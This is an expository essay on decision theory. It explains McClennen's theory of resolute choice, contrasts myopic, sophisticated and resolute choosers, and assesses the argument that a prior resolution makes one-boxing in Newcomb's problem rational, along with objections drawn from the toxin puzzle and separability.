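# Resolute Choice and One-Boxing in Newcomb's Problem

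## Newcomb's problem and McClennen's theory of resolute choice

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published the first analysis of it in 1969. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already forecast her choice, and put the million in the opaque box if the forecast was one-boxing but left it empty if the forecast was two-boxing. The agent knows all of this, and knows that the predictor is right 99% of the time, about one-boxers and two-boxers alike.

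| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The case for taking both boxes is what decision theorists call a dominance argument. In each column of the table, whatever the predictor did, two-boxing pays $1,000 more than one-boxing, and nothing the agent does now can alter what is in the opaque box. The case for taking one box rests on how much money she can expect given each choice. If she takes one box, there is a 99% chance that the million is there, so she can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. If she takes both, she can expect 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000.

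A general theory supports each argument. Under causal decision theory (CDT), one should choose the act with the best expected causal consequences. The agent's act has no influence on the contents of the boxes, so her probability *p* that the million is there is the same whichever act she is evaluating. One-boxing is therefore worth *p* × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, whatever the value of *p*. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), one should choose the act that would be the best news about the outcome. Learning that she has taken one box would be excellent news about what is inside it, so EDT favours one-boxing. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, 39.0% favoured two-boxing and 31.2% favoured one-boxing.

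CDT and EDT both assess a single act at the moment of choice. The American philosopher Edward McClennen asked instead what a rational agent should do about a plan she adopted earlier. His answer gives another argument for one-boxing, one that does not require her to treat her own act as evidence. The theory is not about Newcomb's problem in particular, and a simpler example introduces it better.

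### Three ways to choose over time

Decision theorists draw a problem with several steps as a tree. Squares mark the points where the agent chooses, circles mark the points where chance determines what happens next, and each branch ends in an outcome. A plan specifies what to do at every later choice point the agent may reach.

Ulysses's route home passes the island of the Sirens. At the first square he either steers clear of the island or sails close enough to hear the singing. If he sails close, he comes to a second square, where he either holds his course for home or lands and never leaves. Before setting out, he values steering clear at 1, sailing close and holding his course at 2, and sailing close and landing at 0. He also knows that once he hears the song he will want to land.

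A myopic chooser adopts the plan that looks best now without asking whether he will follow it. Myopic Ulysses sails close, intending to hold his course, but when he hears the song he lands and gets 0.

A sophisticated chooser reasons backward from the end of the decision tree. He predicts that he would land at the second square, so he rules out "sail close and hold course" as a plan he would carry out. The remaining options are landing, worth 0, and steering clear, worth 1, so he steers clear.

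A resolute chooser adopts the plan worth 2 and carries it out because he adopted it. When the singing starts, he would like to land, but he keeps sailing and gets 2.

Lotito's *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* traces the first two kinds of chooser to the economist Robert Strotz, who described them in 1956. McClennen added the third and gave all three a common formal treatment.

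Homer's Ulysses instead had his crew tie him to the mast. Binding himself this way changed the decision tree by removing the option to land. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) also describes a milder device, the penalty, as when a worker who doubts her own thrift signs up for a retirement fund that charges heavily for early withdrawals. Binding usually has a drawback. Ulysses hears the song and gets home, but he suffers the humiliation and discomfort of the ropes, so he ends up with less than 2. The resolute chooser leaves the tree unchanged and does not land, even though he could do so without penalty.

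Ulysses is a slightly awkward illustration, because the song changes what he wants. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), resolute choice departs from sophisticated choice only under conditions that Ulysses, with his altered attitudes, does not meet. Lotito, however, applies resolute choice to a decision tree with the same structure, by the economist Peter Hammond. In it, a person would most like to try a drug and stop in time, would next prefer to abstain, and knows that once he starts he will want to go on. Lotito's resolute agent tries the drug and stops. The Ulysses story still illustrates the three procedures, but McClennen built his theory for agents whose tastes do not change.

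### Three conditions that conflict

McClennen rejects the view that the sophisticated chooser is rational and the resolute one merely stubborn. His argument rests on three conditions, each of which looks reasonable on its own. Lotito distinguishes three standpoints from which an agent who has reached a later point in a decision tree can judge her options. The outset verdict is what the plans she judged acceptable at the start require from that point on. The on-the-spot verdict is what she judges acceptable once she is there. The fresh-start verdict is what she would judge acceptable if she met the same options as a new problem, with no history and no closed-off branches.

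Dynamic consistency requires the on-the-spot verdict to match the outset verdict at any point where an acceptable plan is still under way, so the agent later does what her adopted plan says she will do. Separability requires the on-the-spot verdict to match the fresh-start verdict, so her choice depends only on what can still happen, not on earlier plans or on possibilities that are no longer open. McClennen's remaining condition, normal-form/extensive-form coincidence, requires that a plan be acceptable as a series of steps exactly when it would be acceptable as a single choice, made at the start, that fixed all the steps.

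Ulysses cannot satisfy all of them. Suppose he could settle the whole voyage by pulling one lever in the harbour. He would pull the lever for "sail close and hold course", worth 2. By coincidence, that plan is also the acceptable one when he must carry it out step by step, so the outset verdict at the island is to hold course. The fresh-start verdict at the island is to land. His on-the-spot verdict cannot match both, and each kind of chooser escapes by giving up a different condition:

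- The myopic chooser gives up dynamic consistency. He plans to hold course and lands.
- The sophisticated chooser gives up coincidence. He would pull the lever for the plan worth 2, yet he rejects the same plan when he has to execute it himself.
- The resolute chooser gives up separability. He holds his course at a point where, had he drifted there without a plan, he would have landed.

So sophisticated choice is not a neutral default either, because the agent ranks the same courses of action differently depending on whether she can fix all their steps at once. Most critics of McClennen think that giving up separability is worse, and their arguments need their own discussion.

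### What the 1990 book was for

McClennen's (1990) *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* addresses expected utility theory, on which the value of a gamble is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the outcome's probability. One of the theory's axioms, independence, requires that an agent who prefers A to B also prefer a gamble that gives A with some probability and a third prize otherwise to the same gamble with B in place of A.

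Many people violate the independence axiom. In an example McClennen takes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, A is $2,400 for certain, and B is a 33/34 chance of $2,500 and otherwise nothing. Someone may prefer A because it is certain, yet prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. These last two gambles are B and A, each mixed with a 66% chance of nothing. No assignment of utilities fits both preferences, because if A has a higher expected utility than B, it still does after both are mixed with the same chance of nothing.

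The same choice can be spread over time. A draw first leaves the agent with nothing with probability 66%, and with probability 34% lets her choose between A and B. Before the draw, she thinks the best plan is to choose B if she gets that far. But if she does, A offers $2,400 for certain while B is a gamble, and she prefers A. Her tastes have not changed, and the conflict between her plan and her later preference comes entirely from her violation of independence.

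McClennen adds an alternative at the start, a 34% chance of $2,401 and a 66% chance of $1, and Lotito works through this version in detail. The agent ranks the alternative just above the plan of choosing A and below the plan of choosing B. The myopic chooser plans to choose B but switches to A, so she ends up with the plan she ranks lowest. The sophisticated chooser foresees the switch and takes the alternative. The resolute chooser plans to choose B and does so. These three outcomes correspond to the 0, 1 and 2 of the Ulysses story, but here the agent's preferences don't change.

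Hammond had used cases of this kind to argue for expected utility theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory, his argument is that only an agent who conforms to the theory can always count on completing the path she judges best. Any other agent will sometimes choose a course that she herself considers worse than another she could have followed if her later preferences had been different. If that is right, agents who violate independence must do badly over time, and the axiom is a requirement of rationality.

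In his closing chapter, *Conclusions* (1990), McClennen grants that independence follows from dynamic consistency, separability and "plan reduction", which combines coincidence with the requirement to rank plans by the prospects they lead to. But he points out that someone who finds a violation of independence sensible can conclude that at least one of these premises is false. She might keep separability and qualify coincidence, as a sophisticated chooser does, and then the derivation of independence fails. Or she might drop separability and be resolute. In the chapter *Connections* (1990), McClennen describes the main task of the book as showing that resolute choice is a "pragmatically defensible solution" for agents who cannot square their evaluations with expected utility. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) continues the dispute, defending independence with schemes in which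 an agent who violates it trades her way to a loss.

Sophisticated choosers also avoid breaking their plans, so McClennen needed a reason to prefer resolute choice to sophisticated choice. He argues that sophisticated choice can be wasteful. In *The feasibility of resolute choice* (1990), he describes agents who pay an outsider a modest fee for a service they could have performed themselves, and who end up worse off whatever happens.

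Jaffray (2013), in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, gives an example in which a sophisticated chooser loses money that a resolute chooser would keep. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion, and the agent dislikes betting at unknown odds. A coin is tossed first. On heads she may bet on red, or on black with a small bonus that she keeps whichever ball is drawn. On tails she may bet on red, or on yellow with the same bonus. Before the toss, the plan "black on heads, yellow on tails" is attractive because it wins with probability exactly one third, however the 60 balls divide, and also pays the bonus. After the toss, she faces unknown odds on black alone or yellow alone, and would rather bet on red. The sophisticated chooser foresees this, so at the start she accepts a rival offer of the same combined bet with half the bonus. Whatever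 the results of the toss and the draw, she ends up half a bonus poorer than a resolute chooser who stuck to the original plan.

All of this assumes that people can carry out their resolutions. McClennen knew that his opponents would deny this, and he opens the same chapter with their objection.

### Cooperation between earlier and later selves

McClennen holds that the later self should follow the plan out of cooperation with the earlier self rather than mere obedience, which would be a poor reason. Jaffray quotes him describing resolute choice as "a cooperative arrangement between his present self and his relevant future selves". The later self has a reason to cooperate when the arrangement leaves her, as well as the earlier self, better off than if the earlier self had been unable to rely on her.

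Adrian Piper gives a numerical example of resolute choice in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*. Irene wants to diet but expects to give up later. She could have her dentist wire her jaw shut. The earlier Irene values sticking to the diet at 5, the wired jaw at 4 and abandoning the diet at 1. The later Irene values them at 3, 1 and 5. If the earlier Irene cannot trust the later one, she goes to the dentist, and they get 4 and 1. If she can trust her to stay resolved, they get 5 and 3, so both do better than with the wire and save its cost. Piper's chapter *McClennen on Resolute Choice* stresses that coordination over time saves resources that the agent values both when she plans and when she acts.

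The later Irene would still most prefer to abandon the diet with her jaw unwired. McClennen thinks she has this option only because the earlier Irene counted on her not to take it. It is hard to say whether that gives her a reason to keep to the diet once the dentist is no longer involved. The justification also clearly covers only cases where both selves gain. The urn is one of these cases, since after heads the resolute agent holds a bet on black with the whole bonus, while the sophisticated agent holds the same bet with half. It is less certain that Ulysses is another, because the values 2, 1 and 0 are those he holds in the harbour, and they don't show whether he gains anything by sailing on once he is listening to the Sirens.

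McClennen's talk of selves rests on a view of rationality that he shares with the philosopher David Gauthier. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on dynamic choice, they hold that being rational means acting on the deliberative procedure that best serves one's concerns, and that this procedure does not always pick the act that best serves them. Their test case is Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A billionaire will pay an agent a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin causes a day of painful illness but no lasting harm. She does not have to drink it to be paid, and the money arrives hours before she would drink it.

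An agent who decides each act afresh can see that by the afternoon she will have nothing to gain from drinking the toxin. She expects not to drink it, so she cannot form the intention to drink, and she gets no money. A resolute agent forms the intention, collects the million and drinks. For McClennen, rationality should let an agent benefit from plans she did well to adopt, and it would be a liability if it kept her from getting the million. As in Newcomb's problem, the payment depends on what the agent is set to do and is settled before she does it.

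## The argument from a prior resolution to taking one box

In the usual version of Newcomb's problem, the agent learns of the game when the boxes are already in front of her. A resolute chooser must be able to adopt a plan before then, so the argument for one-boxing starts from a version with a longer timetable. On Monday the agent learns the rules and the predictor's record. On Tuesday she adopts a plan. On Wednesday the predictor studies her, predicts her choice, and fills the opaque box or leaves it empty. On Friday she takes one box or both.

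The decision tree has a square for Tuesday's plan, a circle for Wednesday's forecast and another square for Friday's act. Both acts are open to the agent on Friday, whatever she planned. The predictor is 99% accurate about what people do on Friday, so a plan she will later abandon is unlikely to get her the million.

The argument runs as follows:

1. Before the prediction, the plan to take one box has better causal consequences than the plan to take both.
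2. The agent can adopt the one-box plan and keep to it without binding herself.
3. If it was rational to adopt a plan, it is rational to carry it out, provided the agent has learned nothing that she did not foresee when she adopted it.
4. So it is rational for her to take one box on Friday.

The argument has no premise that the agent's act is evidence about what is in the box. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz reports that few of the one-boxers in his undergraduate class followed evidential decision theory. The one-boxers argued that committing to one-boxing would make it likely that the million goes into the box.

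### What the plan is worth on Tuesday

On Tuesday the predictor has not yet acted, so the agent's plan can still influence the forecast. If she keeps to it, the one-box plan is worth $990,000 and the two-box plan $11,000, the same figures that EDT gives on Friday. On Tuesday these figures measure causal influence, because the plan shapes what she is set to do, the predictor detects this, and the forecast determines what goes into the box. A defender of CDT can accept all of this. Schwarz calls it uncontroversial that an agent who can commit herself to one-boxing then should do so.

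The predictor does not have to be nearly this good. Let *q* be the probability that the forecast is right. The one-box plan is worth *q* × $1,000,000. The two-box plan is worth *q* × $1,000 + (1 − *q*) × $1,001,000, which simplifies to $1,001,000 − *q* × $1,000,000. The one-box plan is better when 2,000,000*q* exceeds 1,001,000, or when *q* exceeds 50.05%. The threshold is so low because the transparent box holds so little compared with the $1,000,000 that may be in the opaque box. If the transparent box held $100,000, the threshold would be 55%.

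In *Success-First Decision Theories*, Greene (2018) uses two imagined experiments to explain how causal reasoning can support either choice. In the first, the experimenter varies the act and holds the forecast fixed, and everyone who takes both boxes ends up $1,000 richer than if she had taken one. In the second, the experimenter varies the agent's decision theory, beginning early enough for the theory to affect the forecast. Agents whose theory recommends one-boxing then tend to get $1 million, and the others tend to get $1,000. Both experiments measure causal effects. Premise 1 relies on an experiment of the second type, but one that varies the agent's plan rather than her whole decision theory.

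The Smoking Lesion, another case Greene discusses, shows that the argument does not simply reproduce EDT's advice. A medical condition tends to cause both smoking and cancer, and smoking does no harm. On the usual reading, EDT advises a person who would enjoy smoking to abstain, because smoking would be bad news about her health. But resolving to abstain, even years in advance, would not affect whether she has the condition. Premise 1 therefore has no counterpart in this case, and the argument gives her no reason to abstain.

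### Keeping the plan without a device

The three kinds of chooser get different results in the longer game. Suppose that each values every dollar equally and, when she evaluates her options afresh, maximises expected utility as CDT prescribes.

| Chooser | Friday's act | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic | Plans to take one box, takes both | $11,000 |
| Sophisticated, with no way to bind herself | Takes both | $11,000 |
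| Sophisticated, with a binding device that costs *c* | Takes one | $990,000 − *c* |
| Resolute | Takes one | $990,000 |

The myopic chooser's plan does not help her. *The philosopher's paradox* (Viger, Hoefer and Viger 2019) describes a player who sincerely convinces herself that she will take one box. At the last moment she reasons that, since she convinced herself, she must have convinced the predictor too, so she takes both. A good predictor foresees such changes of mind, and would still be right 99% of the time if everyone tried this.

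The sophisticated chooser knows on Tuesday that on Friday she will want both boxes. If someone offers to lock the transparent box, she will pay up to $979,000, the difference between the two plans. The lock works as well as a resolution because Newcomb's predictor forecasts the act, but the resolute chooser gets the same benefit without paying. Such a device would be useless in the toxin puzzle, because the billionaire pays for an intention, and a machine that pours the toxin down the agent's throat does not give her one.

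The case also fits McClennen's idea of cooperation between selves better than Irene's diet does. Irene's earlier and later selves want different things, whereas here both selves want money, and the Friday self can expect far more of it if the Tuesday self was able to rely on her.

Whether an agent can keep the plan by resolve alone depends partly on what kind of agent she is. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, distinguishes two senses in which an agent can bind herself. In one, she has extra options in her decision tree, like the lock on the box. In the other, she has the willpower to carry out whatever she plans. Meacham points out that willpower does not improve the results of an agent who always obeys standard decision theory. If she carried out a plan that the theory forbids, she would no longer be such an agent.

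So premise 2 is false of an agent who applies CDT afresh on Friday, however strong her will. It can be true of an agent who accepts premise 3. On Tuesday she can count on herself to follow her plan because she expects to regard it as a reason on Friday. The argument therefore depends mostly on premise 3.

Schwarz does not accept that premise, but he grants, at least for the sake of argument, that ideally rational agents would bind themselves on Tuesday and so would take one box on Friday. He thinks of a bound agent as an automaton that executes a plan and takes one box without deciding to. In his view, nobody can rationally decide to take one box. McClennen's resolute agent, by contrast, does decide on Friday, with both options open.

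### From a rational plan to a rational act

Premise 3 closely resembles Gauthier's claim in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that if it is rational to adopt a disposition to choose in a certain way, it is rational to act on that disposition. Greene also attributes the idea to a paper of 1988/89, and restates it as the principle that if it maximises expected utility at some time *t*₀ to follow a plan that involves doing A at a later time *t*₁, then the agent should do A at *t*₁.

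MacIntosh (1991), in *Retaliation Rationalized*, describes Gauthier's arguments as depending on situations where intending an act maximises expected utility but performing it does not. In deterrence, for example, a sincere intention to retaliate may prevent an attack, though retaliating after an attack would only add to the damage. Gauthier controversially infers that if the intention is rational, so is the act, a principle he later restricted.

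The principle leaves open which moment counts as *t*₀, and in Newcomb's problem the recommended choice depends on that moment. On Tuesday the best plan is to take one box. On Thursday, when the predictor has finished, the best plan is to take both. Greene reads McClennen's theory as a way to settle which moment matters. He sets aside the psychology of resolve and compares a resolution to a "temporal anchor", which the agent sets when she recognises that a plan maximises expected utility. When she later has to act, she follows the ranking her options had at that earlier time. If she resolved on Tuesday to take one box, then resolute choice recommends one-boxing on Friday. An agent who first hears of the game on Friday has made no earlier resolution, so the argument as it stands does not apply to her.

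Greene applies the argument to Newcomb's problem. McClennen developed his own version for the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice* (McClennen 1988) discusses Gauthier's claim that it can be rational to be disposed to cooperate with others who share that disposition. If the players can recognise each other's dispositions, a player known to defect whenever it pays will be left out of profitable arrangements. He would most like to be trusted and then defect, but he cannot expect trust from a player who knows his disposition. The agent in Newcomb's problem is in much the same position, because she would most like the $1,001,000 she would get by taking both boxes after a forecast of one-boxing, and an accurate predictor makes that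 outcome rare.

McClennen also denies that the resolute agent acts against her preferences at the moment of choice. On his account, she maximises her preferences among the available acts, but not her preferences among outcomes considered apart from how she reached them. On Friday, she can rank $1,001,000 above $1,000,000 and still prefer taking one box, because that is the act she planned. McClennen therefore isn't asking her to choose an act she disprefers, though a critic will ask why the plan should affect her preference once the money is in place.

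Premise 3 and EDT give different recommendations in a variant where both boxes are transparent. On Friday the agent can see the million, so her choice can no longer give her evidence about whether it is there, and EDT, like CDT, recommends taking both boxes. The resolute agent still takes only the box with the million. She foresaw on Tuesday that she would probably see a full box, so she has learned nothing that would release her from the plan.

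The plan is harder to carry out when the predictor has made a mistake. "Take one box whatever I see" is still worth $990,000 on Tuesday, but one time in a hundred it requires her to leave with nothing when she can see $1,000 she could take. She might prefer a plan that makes an exception for an empty box. Viger and colleagues call someone with such a plan a cooperative responder, and they note that the predictor can't be wrong about her. If the predictor forecasts one-boxing, the box is full and she takes only the million, and if it forecasts two-boxing, the box is empty and she takes the thousand. If the predictor picks between these forecasts at random, she can expect $500,500, so the exception costs her almost half the value of the stricter plan.

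### A conflict without unusual preferences

In McClennen's 1990 book, the conflict between plan and act arises because the agent's preferences violate the independence axiom. A defender of expected utility theory can tell her to change her preferences.

That advice doesn't help in Newcomb's problem. The agent conforms to expected utility theory and values money on Friday just as she did on Tuesday. But by Friday she can no longer influence what is in the opaque box, as her plan could on Tuesday. Hammond's promise that such an agent can complete the path she judges best holds for trees in which the chances don't depend on her plan, but the predictor makes them depend on it.

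McClennen's conditions conflict here as they did for Ulysses. The agent's plan from Tuesday is to take one box, but if she treated Friday's choice as a new problem, she would take both under CDT. She can follow the plan only by giving up separability.

The Newcomb argument extends the case for resolute choice to agents with orthodox preferences, but it lacks one advantage of McClennen's argument. In the urn example, the resolute chooser ends up richer than the sophisticated one however the coin lands and whichever ball is drawn. In Newcomb's problem, she is certain to end up richer only if the sophisticated chooser paid for a binding device and received the same forecast. If the sophisticated chooser takes both boxes instead, the resolute chooser does better only on average, because their plans lead to different forecasts. Given the same forecast, the two-boxer gets $1,000 more.

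### One-boxing as part of a single decision

Two other arguments for one-boxing also connect the agent's act to her earlier state of mind, but neither treats her choice on Friday as a separate choice governed by an earlier plan.

In *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, Spohn (2012) argues that a causal decision theorist should take one box, though he had defended two-boxing since 1976. He draws the problem as a graph whose arrows stand for causal influence. In the standard graph, the act and the prediction each influence the payoff but not each other, so two-boxing is the better choice. Spohn then adds a separate node for the decision, meaning the whole complex of beliefs and desires that ends in an intention. He calls the result a reflexive model because it represents the agent's own decision among the causes of what happens. If she has already decided before the prediction is made, her decision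 causes both the act and the prediction. One-boxing is then the better decision by ordinary causal standards, without backward causation.

For Spohn, being decided includes refusing to reconsider, so on Friday the agent only carries out her decision. He therefore does not need premise 3, but this leaves open what she should do if she does reconsider. His account is also meant to cover agents who first hear of the game when they see the boxes. He suggests that a rational agent may discover by deliberating that she was committed to one-boxing all along, much as people have beliefs about polar bears in Africa without ever having thought about them. He concedes that this sounds strange and may be the weak part of his account.

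Viger and colleagues try to remove the strangeness by treating a decision as an extended process that begins with the interview before the prediction and ends with taking the boxes. They compare it to a golf swing. The follow-through comes after the ball has left the club, so it cannot affect the ball's flight, yet a golfer who intends to stop at impact will hit bad shots, because the parts of a swing aren't independent. In the same way, they argue, a rational person's mental states cohere over time, and her final choice is not independent of the character that the predictor saw. They accept that if a friend the predictor never studied replaces her at the last minute, the friend should take both boxes.

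However, coherence alone does not favour one box. Viger and colleagues' story includes a philosophy student who firmly believes in two-boxing, says so, takes both boxes and wins $1,000. Her choice coheres perfectly with her earlier states of mind. To show that she chose badly, they have to add that she would have done better to commit herself to one box at the outset and follow through. The claim about committing is premise 1, and the claim about following through needs something like premise 3.

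## Objections at the moment of choice, and the replies

### Separability

One objection is that a plan the agent made on Tuesday shouldn't matter on Friday, when the money is already in place. This challenges premise 3, the step from a rational plan to a rational act.

Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* relies on separability, the principle that only what can still happen matters to a choice. He assumes the principle for most of the book, then defends it near the end by distinguishing six ways an agent might be resolute and arguing that none of them works. Three of the six bear on Newcomb's problem.

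In the first, the agent takes one box although, all things considered, she prefers to take both. Gustafsson thinks this is plainly irrational, because her preferences should already reflect everything she cares about. Gauthier had defended keeping the plan on the ground that it still gives her more than she could have expected on Tuesday without it. Gustafsson, following the philosopher Michael Bratman, replies that this comparison is out of date by the time she acts, because on Friday the forecast has already been made and the alternative to keeping the plan is breaking it.

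In the second, adopting the plan changes her preferences, so that on Friday she prefers to take one box. This is close to McClennen's own account. Gustafsson objects that an agent who has to change her preferences to avoid exploitation has conceded that the old ones were irrational. This objection has little force here, since the agent started out preferring more money to less. His other objection does apply. If she can change her preferences on Tuesday, doing so is an extra option that belongs in the decision tree and may have a cost, which makes it look more like locking the transparent box.

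In the third, she cares about keeping her plans, so she compares "$1,000,000, having kept my plan" with "$1,001,000, having broken it". Gustafsson thinks it is irrational to care about this for its own sake. She adopted the plan to influence the forecast, and that reason no longer applies.

Gustafsson also considers an example from the economist Mark Machina that seems to count against separability. A mother has one treat and two children, and tosses a coin to decide which child gets it. Before the toss she was indifferent between the children, but once Abigail has won, she prefers to give it to Abigail. A possibility that is no longer open seems to affect what she should do. Gustafsson replies that the mother cares about fairness, so Abigail getting the treat fairly is a different outcome from her getting it unfairly. This reply doesn't work for the agent in Newcomb's problem, because she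 cares only about money.

McClennen can reply that the objection assumes separability, which is the principle in dispute. Both sides agree that the second box adds $1,000, but this settles what she should do, whatever she planned, only if separability holds. This is a good reply to someone who simply repeats the dominance argument. It is weaker against Gustafsson, who gives reasons for separability. But his reasons assume that her preference between the two acts on Friday must follow from how she ranks the outcomes without their history, and McClennen rejects that too.

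So neither side can refute the other from premises they share, and it makes sense to compare what each position costs. On Tuesday, an agent who will respect separability can expect $979,000 less than a resolute one, while giving up separability on Friday costs $1,000. A critic will correctly say that by Friday she can no longer do anything to gain the larger sum, but the dispute is about whether that sum should still matter to her.

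### Whether she can form the resolution

Premise 2 holds that the agent can adopt the one-box plan and keep to it without binding herself. Jaffray favours resolute choice but calls its psychological feasibility a fundamental problem, which is to explain why the later self should cooperate. If the successive selves are players in a game, sophisticated choice is the non-cooperative solution. Each self does the best she can given what the later ones will do, so none has a reason to depart from it. Jaffray answers that the selves of one person share some interests and can't hide their intentions from one another, which should make cooperation easier. But being unable to hide intentions could also work against the agent, because if her earlier self can see that her later self will take both boxes, the earlier self can't sincerely resolve to take one.

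*An instability in Newcomb one-boxing* (Pruss 2025) raises a related difficulty. An agent who knows she has the character of a one-boxer also knows what the predictor forecast, so she knows that the million is there. Pruss finds it obvious that she should then take both boxes, though she may predict that she won't, just as people predict their own weakness of will. In his view one-boxing principles are unstable, because an agent who learns that she is firmly committed to them has reason not to act on them. Two-boxing principles don't have this problem, because someone who knows she is a two-boxer expects the opaque box to be empty, and taking the $1,000 still makes sense.

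Pruss compares the chooser to someone who can see into both boxes, and the reply to the transparent-box version applies here too. Evidential decision theory (EDT) no longer supports taking one box, but a resolute chooser has learned nothing she didn't foresee on Tuesday. Pruss's conclusion follows only if she should ignore her plan when she chooses, as separability requires.

Perhaps on Tuesday she can't resolve to do something that she foresees having a reason not to do. Verbeek discusses this worry in *Justifying Rational Choice*, using Wlodek Rabinowicz's notion of a performable plan, which is a plan the agent will have no reason to deviate from once she has started on it. A sophisticated chooser considers only performable plans. But Verbeek argues that separability is what keeps the best plan from being performable. If the later self doesn't have to respect separability, the plan is performable.

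The objection therefore presupposes a sophisticated chooser. An agent who expects to treat her plan as a reason on Friday can foresee keeping it. Foresight alone thus doesn't rule out being resolute, though this doesn't show that any particular person can do it.

Some plans are infeasible for other reasons. Verbeek describes a potential addict who would most like to try a drug and then stop. Lotito's resolute agent does this in a similar case, but Verbeek thinks it would take more willpower than people have, and that the potential addict should abstain. No theory of rationality removes this obstacle, because it is a fact about human beings. Newcomb's problem seems different, since the agent has no craving and the temptation is $1,000 when she can already expect $990,000. If she wavers, it will probably be because she finds the dominance argument persuasive.

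### A reason to intend and a reason to act

Another objection to premise 3 grants that the agent can form the intention and had good reason to. Kavka (1983), in *The Toxin Puzzle*, rules out the easy ways for an agent to earn the billionaire's million by intending to drink the toxin. She may not hire a killer to punish her if she fails to drink, sign away her assets to a political party she dislikes, or have a hypnotist implant the intention. She also can't plan to form the intention and drop it after midnight, because someone who plans to change her mind doesn't intend to drink. She remembers Newcomb's problem and looks for evidence that earlier winners were the ones who drank, but finds that nobody has received the offer before.

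Kavka attributes her difficulty to the nature of intentions, which he takes to be dispositions to act that are based on reasons for acting. She has, in his words, "at least a million reasons" to intend to drink, but no reason to drink. Reasons for action limit what people can intend, just as evidence limits what they can believe.

Burgess (2012), in *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence*, argues that in both puzzles a person can have a reason to intend to do something without having a reason to do it. On this view, the agent has a reason on Tuesday to intend to take one box, but it doesn't become a reason to take one box on Friday.

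The puzzles differ in one way that helps the one-boxer. Someone who sincerely intended at midnight to drink the toxin and changed her mind at breakfast would keep the billionaire's money, whereas Newcomb's predictor would usually foresee the change of mind. The agent therefore has a reason on Tuesday to be someone who will actually take one box. But she has that reason on Tuesday, and it leaves Burgess's question about Friday unanswered.

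Gauthier and McClennen hold that rationality requires an agent who planned to drink the toxin to drink it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on dynamic choice notes that this view is much less popular than resoluteness in some other cases, such as that of Warren Quinn's self-torturer. He gets $10,000 each time he raises an electric current through his body by an imperceptible step, and he can never permanently turn it down. Nearly everyone agrees that he should stop at some point. But stopping spares him pain, whereas drinking the toxin achieves nothing. Friday's choice is more like the toxin case, since leaving the $1,000 behind also achieves nothing.

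Gauthier later adopted a more cautious principle. As Greene reports it, following a plan is rational only if doing so leaves the agent better off than if she had never committed to it. One-boxing meets this condition when the forecast is correct, because she gets $1,000,000 by keeping the plan and would have taken both boxes and received $1,000 without it. Drinking the toxin also meets it, provided that a million dollars is worth a day of illness.

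Carrying out a failed threat does not pass the test. Chappell, in *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, adapts a story that the philosopher Derek Parfit used against Gauthier. Tom always carries out his threats, whatever the cost to himself. He straps on explosives and threatens to kill himself and his neighbour Joe unless Joe shines Tom's shoes. Joe obeys, then takes a pill that disposes him to ignore threats, and others can see that it has. Tom leaves him alone until a mental glitch makes him repeat the threat. Joe ignores it, and Tom carries it out, killing them both.

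Chappell concludes that the disposition was worth having but that acting on it was disastrously foolish. Gauthier's original principle implies that Joe acted rationally. His later test more sensibly implies that Joe acted irrationally, because he would be alive and shining shoes if he had never taken the pill. Tom also fails the test, because he would be alive if he had never committed himself to carrying out threats. The test therefore answers Parfit's example and still supports one-boxing.

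The test has two weaknesses. Bratman's reply applies to it, because the test compares keeping the plan with never having adopted it, and by Friday that alternative is no longer available. The test also limits which plans an agent can use. Greene points out that it helps an agent when she benefits from giving assurances but hurts her when she benefits from making threats, since nobody who understands her will believe the threats.

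Something similar happens in the version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. If the predictor errs and the agent sees an empty box, keeping the plan pays nothing, while without it she would have had $1,000, so the test lets her abandon the plan. But making this exception turns her into the cooperative responder of the previous section, and it can cost her almost half the plan's value. When the box is opaque, she can't see the mistake, and the plan still passes the test because she expects $990,000 with it and $11,000 without it.

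### Success as a standard

McClennen's case for resolute choice depends heavily on the claim that resolute agents do better. Verbeek denies that doing better could show that their method is rational. He compares choice with belief. A careful inquirer can end up with a false belief and a careless one with a true belief, so truth is neither necessary nor sufficient for a belief to be rational. Verbeek thinks success is likewise neither necessary nor sufficient for a method of choice to be rational.

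Gauthier had rejected the comparison between belief and action. He argued that someone in Stalin's Russia might recognise that her life would go better if she believed the party's claims against the evidence. But she could never recognise that an act would make her life go better while the proper methods for achieving success counted against it. Verbeek replies that a successful act should be compared with a true belief, not a useful one, and that nobody can recognise that a belief is true while the proper methods for finding the truth count against it.

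Verbeek also argues that no single method suits every case. Someone who wants to minimise regret should sometimes be resolute, and the potential addict should be sophisticated. A boy who finds girls "yucky", but expects to change his mind in a year or so, could try to prevent that by enrolling in an all-male military school. Verbeek thinks the boy should do nothing about it, which would make the boy a myopic chooser.

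In these examples the agent's preferences or values shift, so it may be unclear which outcome counts as success. That problem doesn't arise in Newcomb's problem, because she wants money all week. Verbeek also keeps a weaker requirement, that an agent be justified in believing her method will succeed. A two-boxer who knows the predictor's record expects $11,000. She fails by comparison with one-boxers, but she still has more than if she had left the $1,000 behind, so even the weaker requirement doesn't decide between one-boxing and two-boxing.

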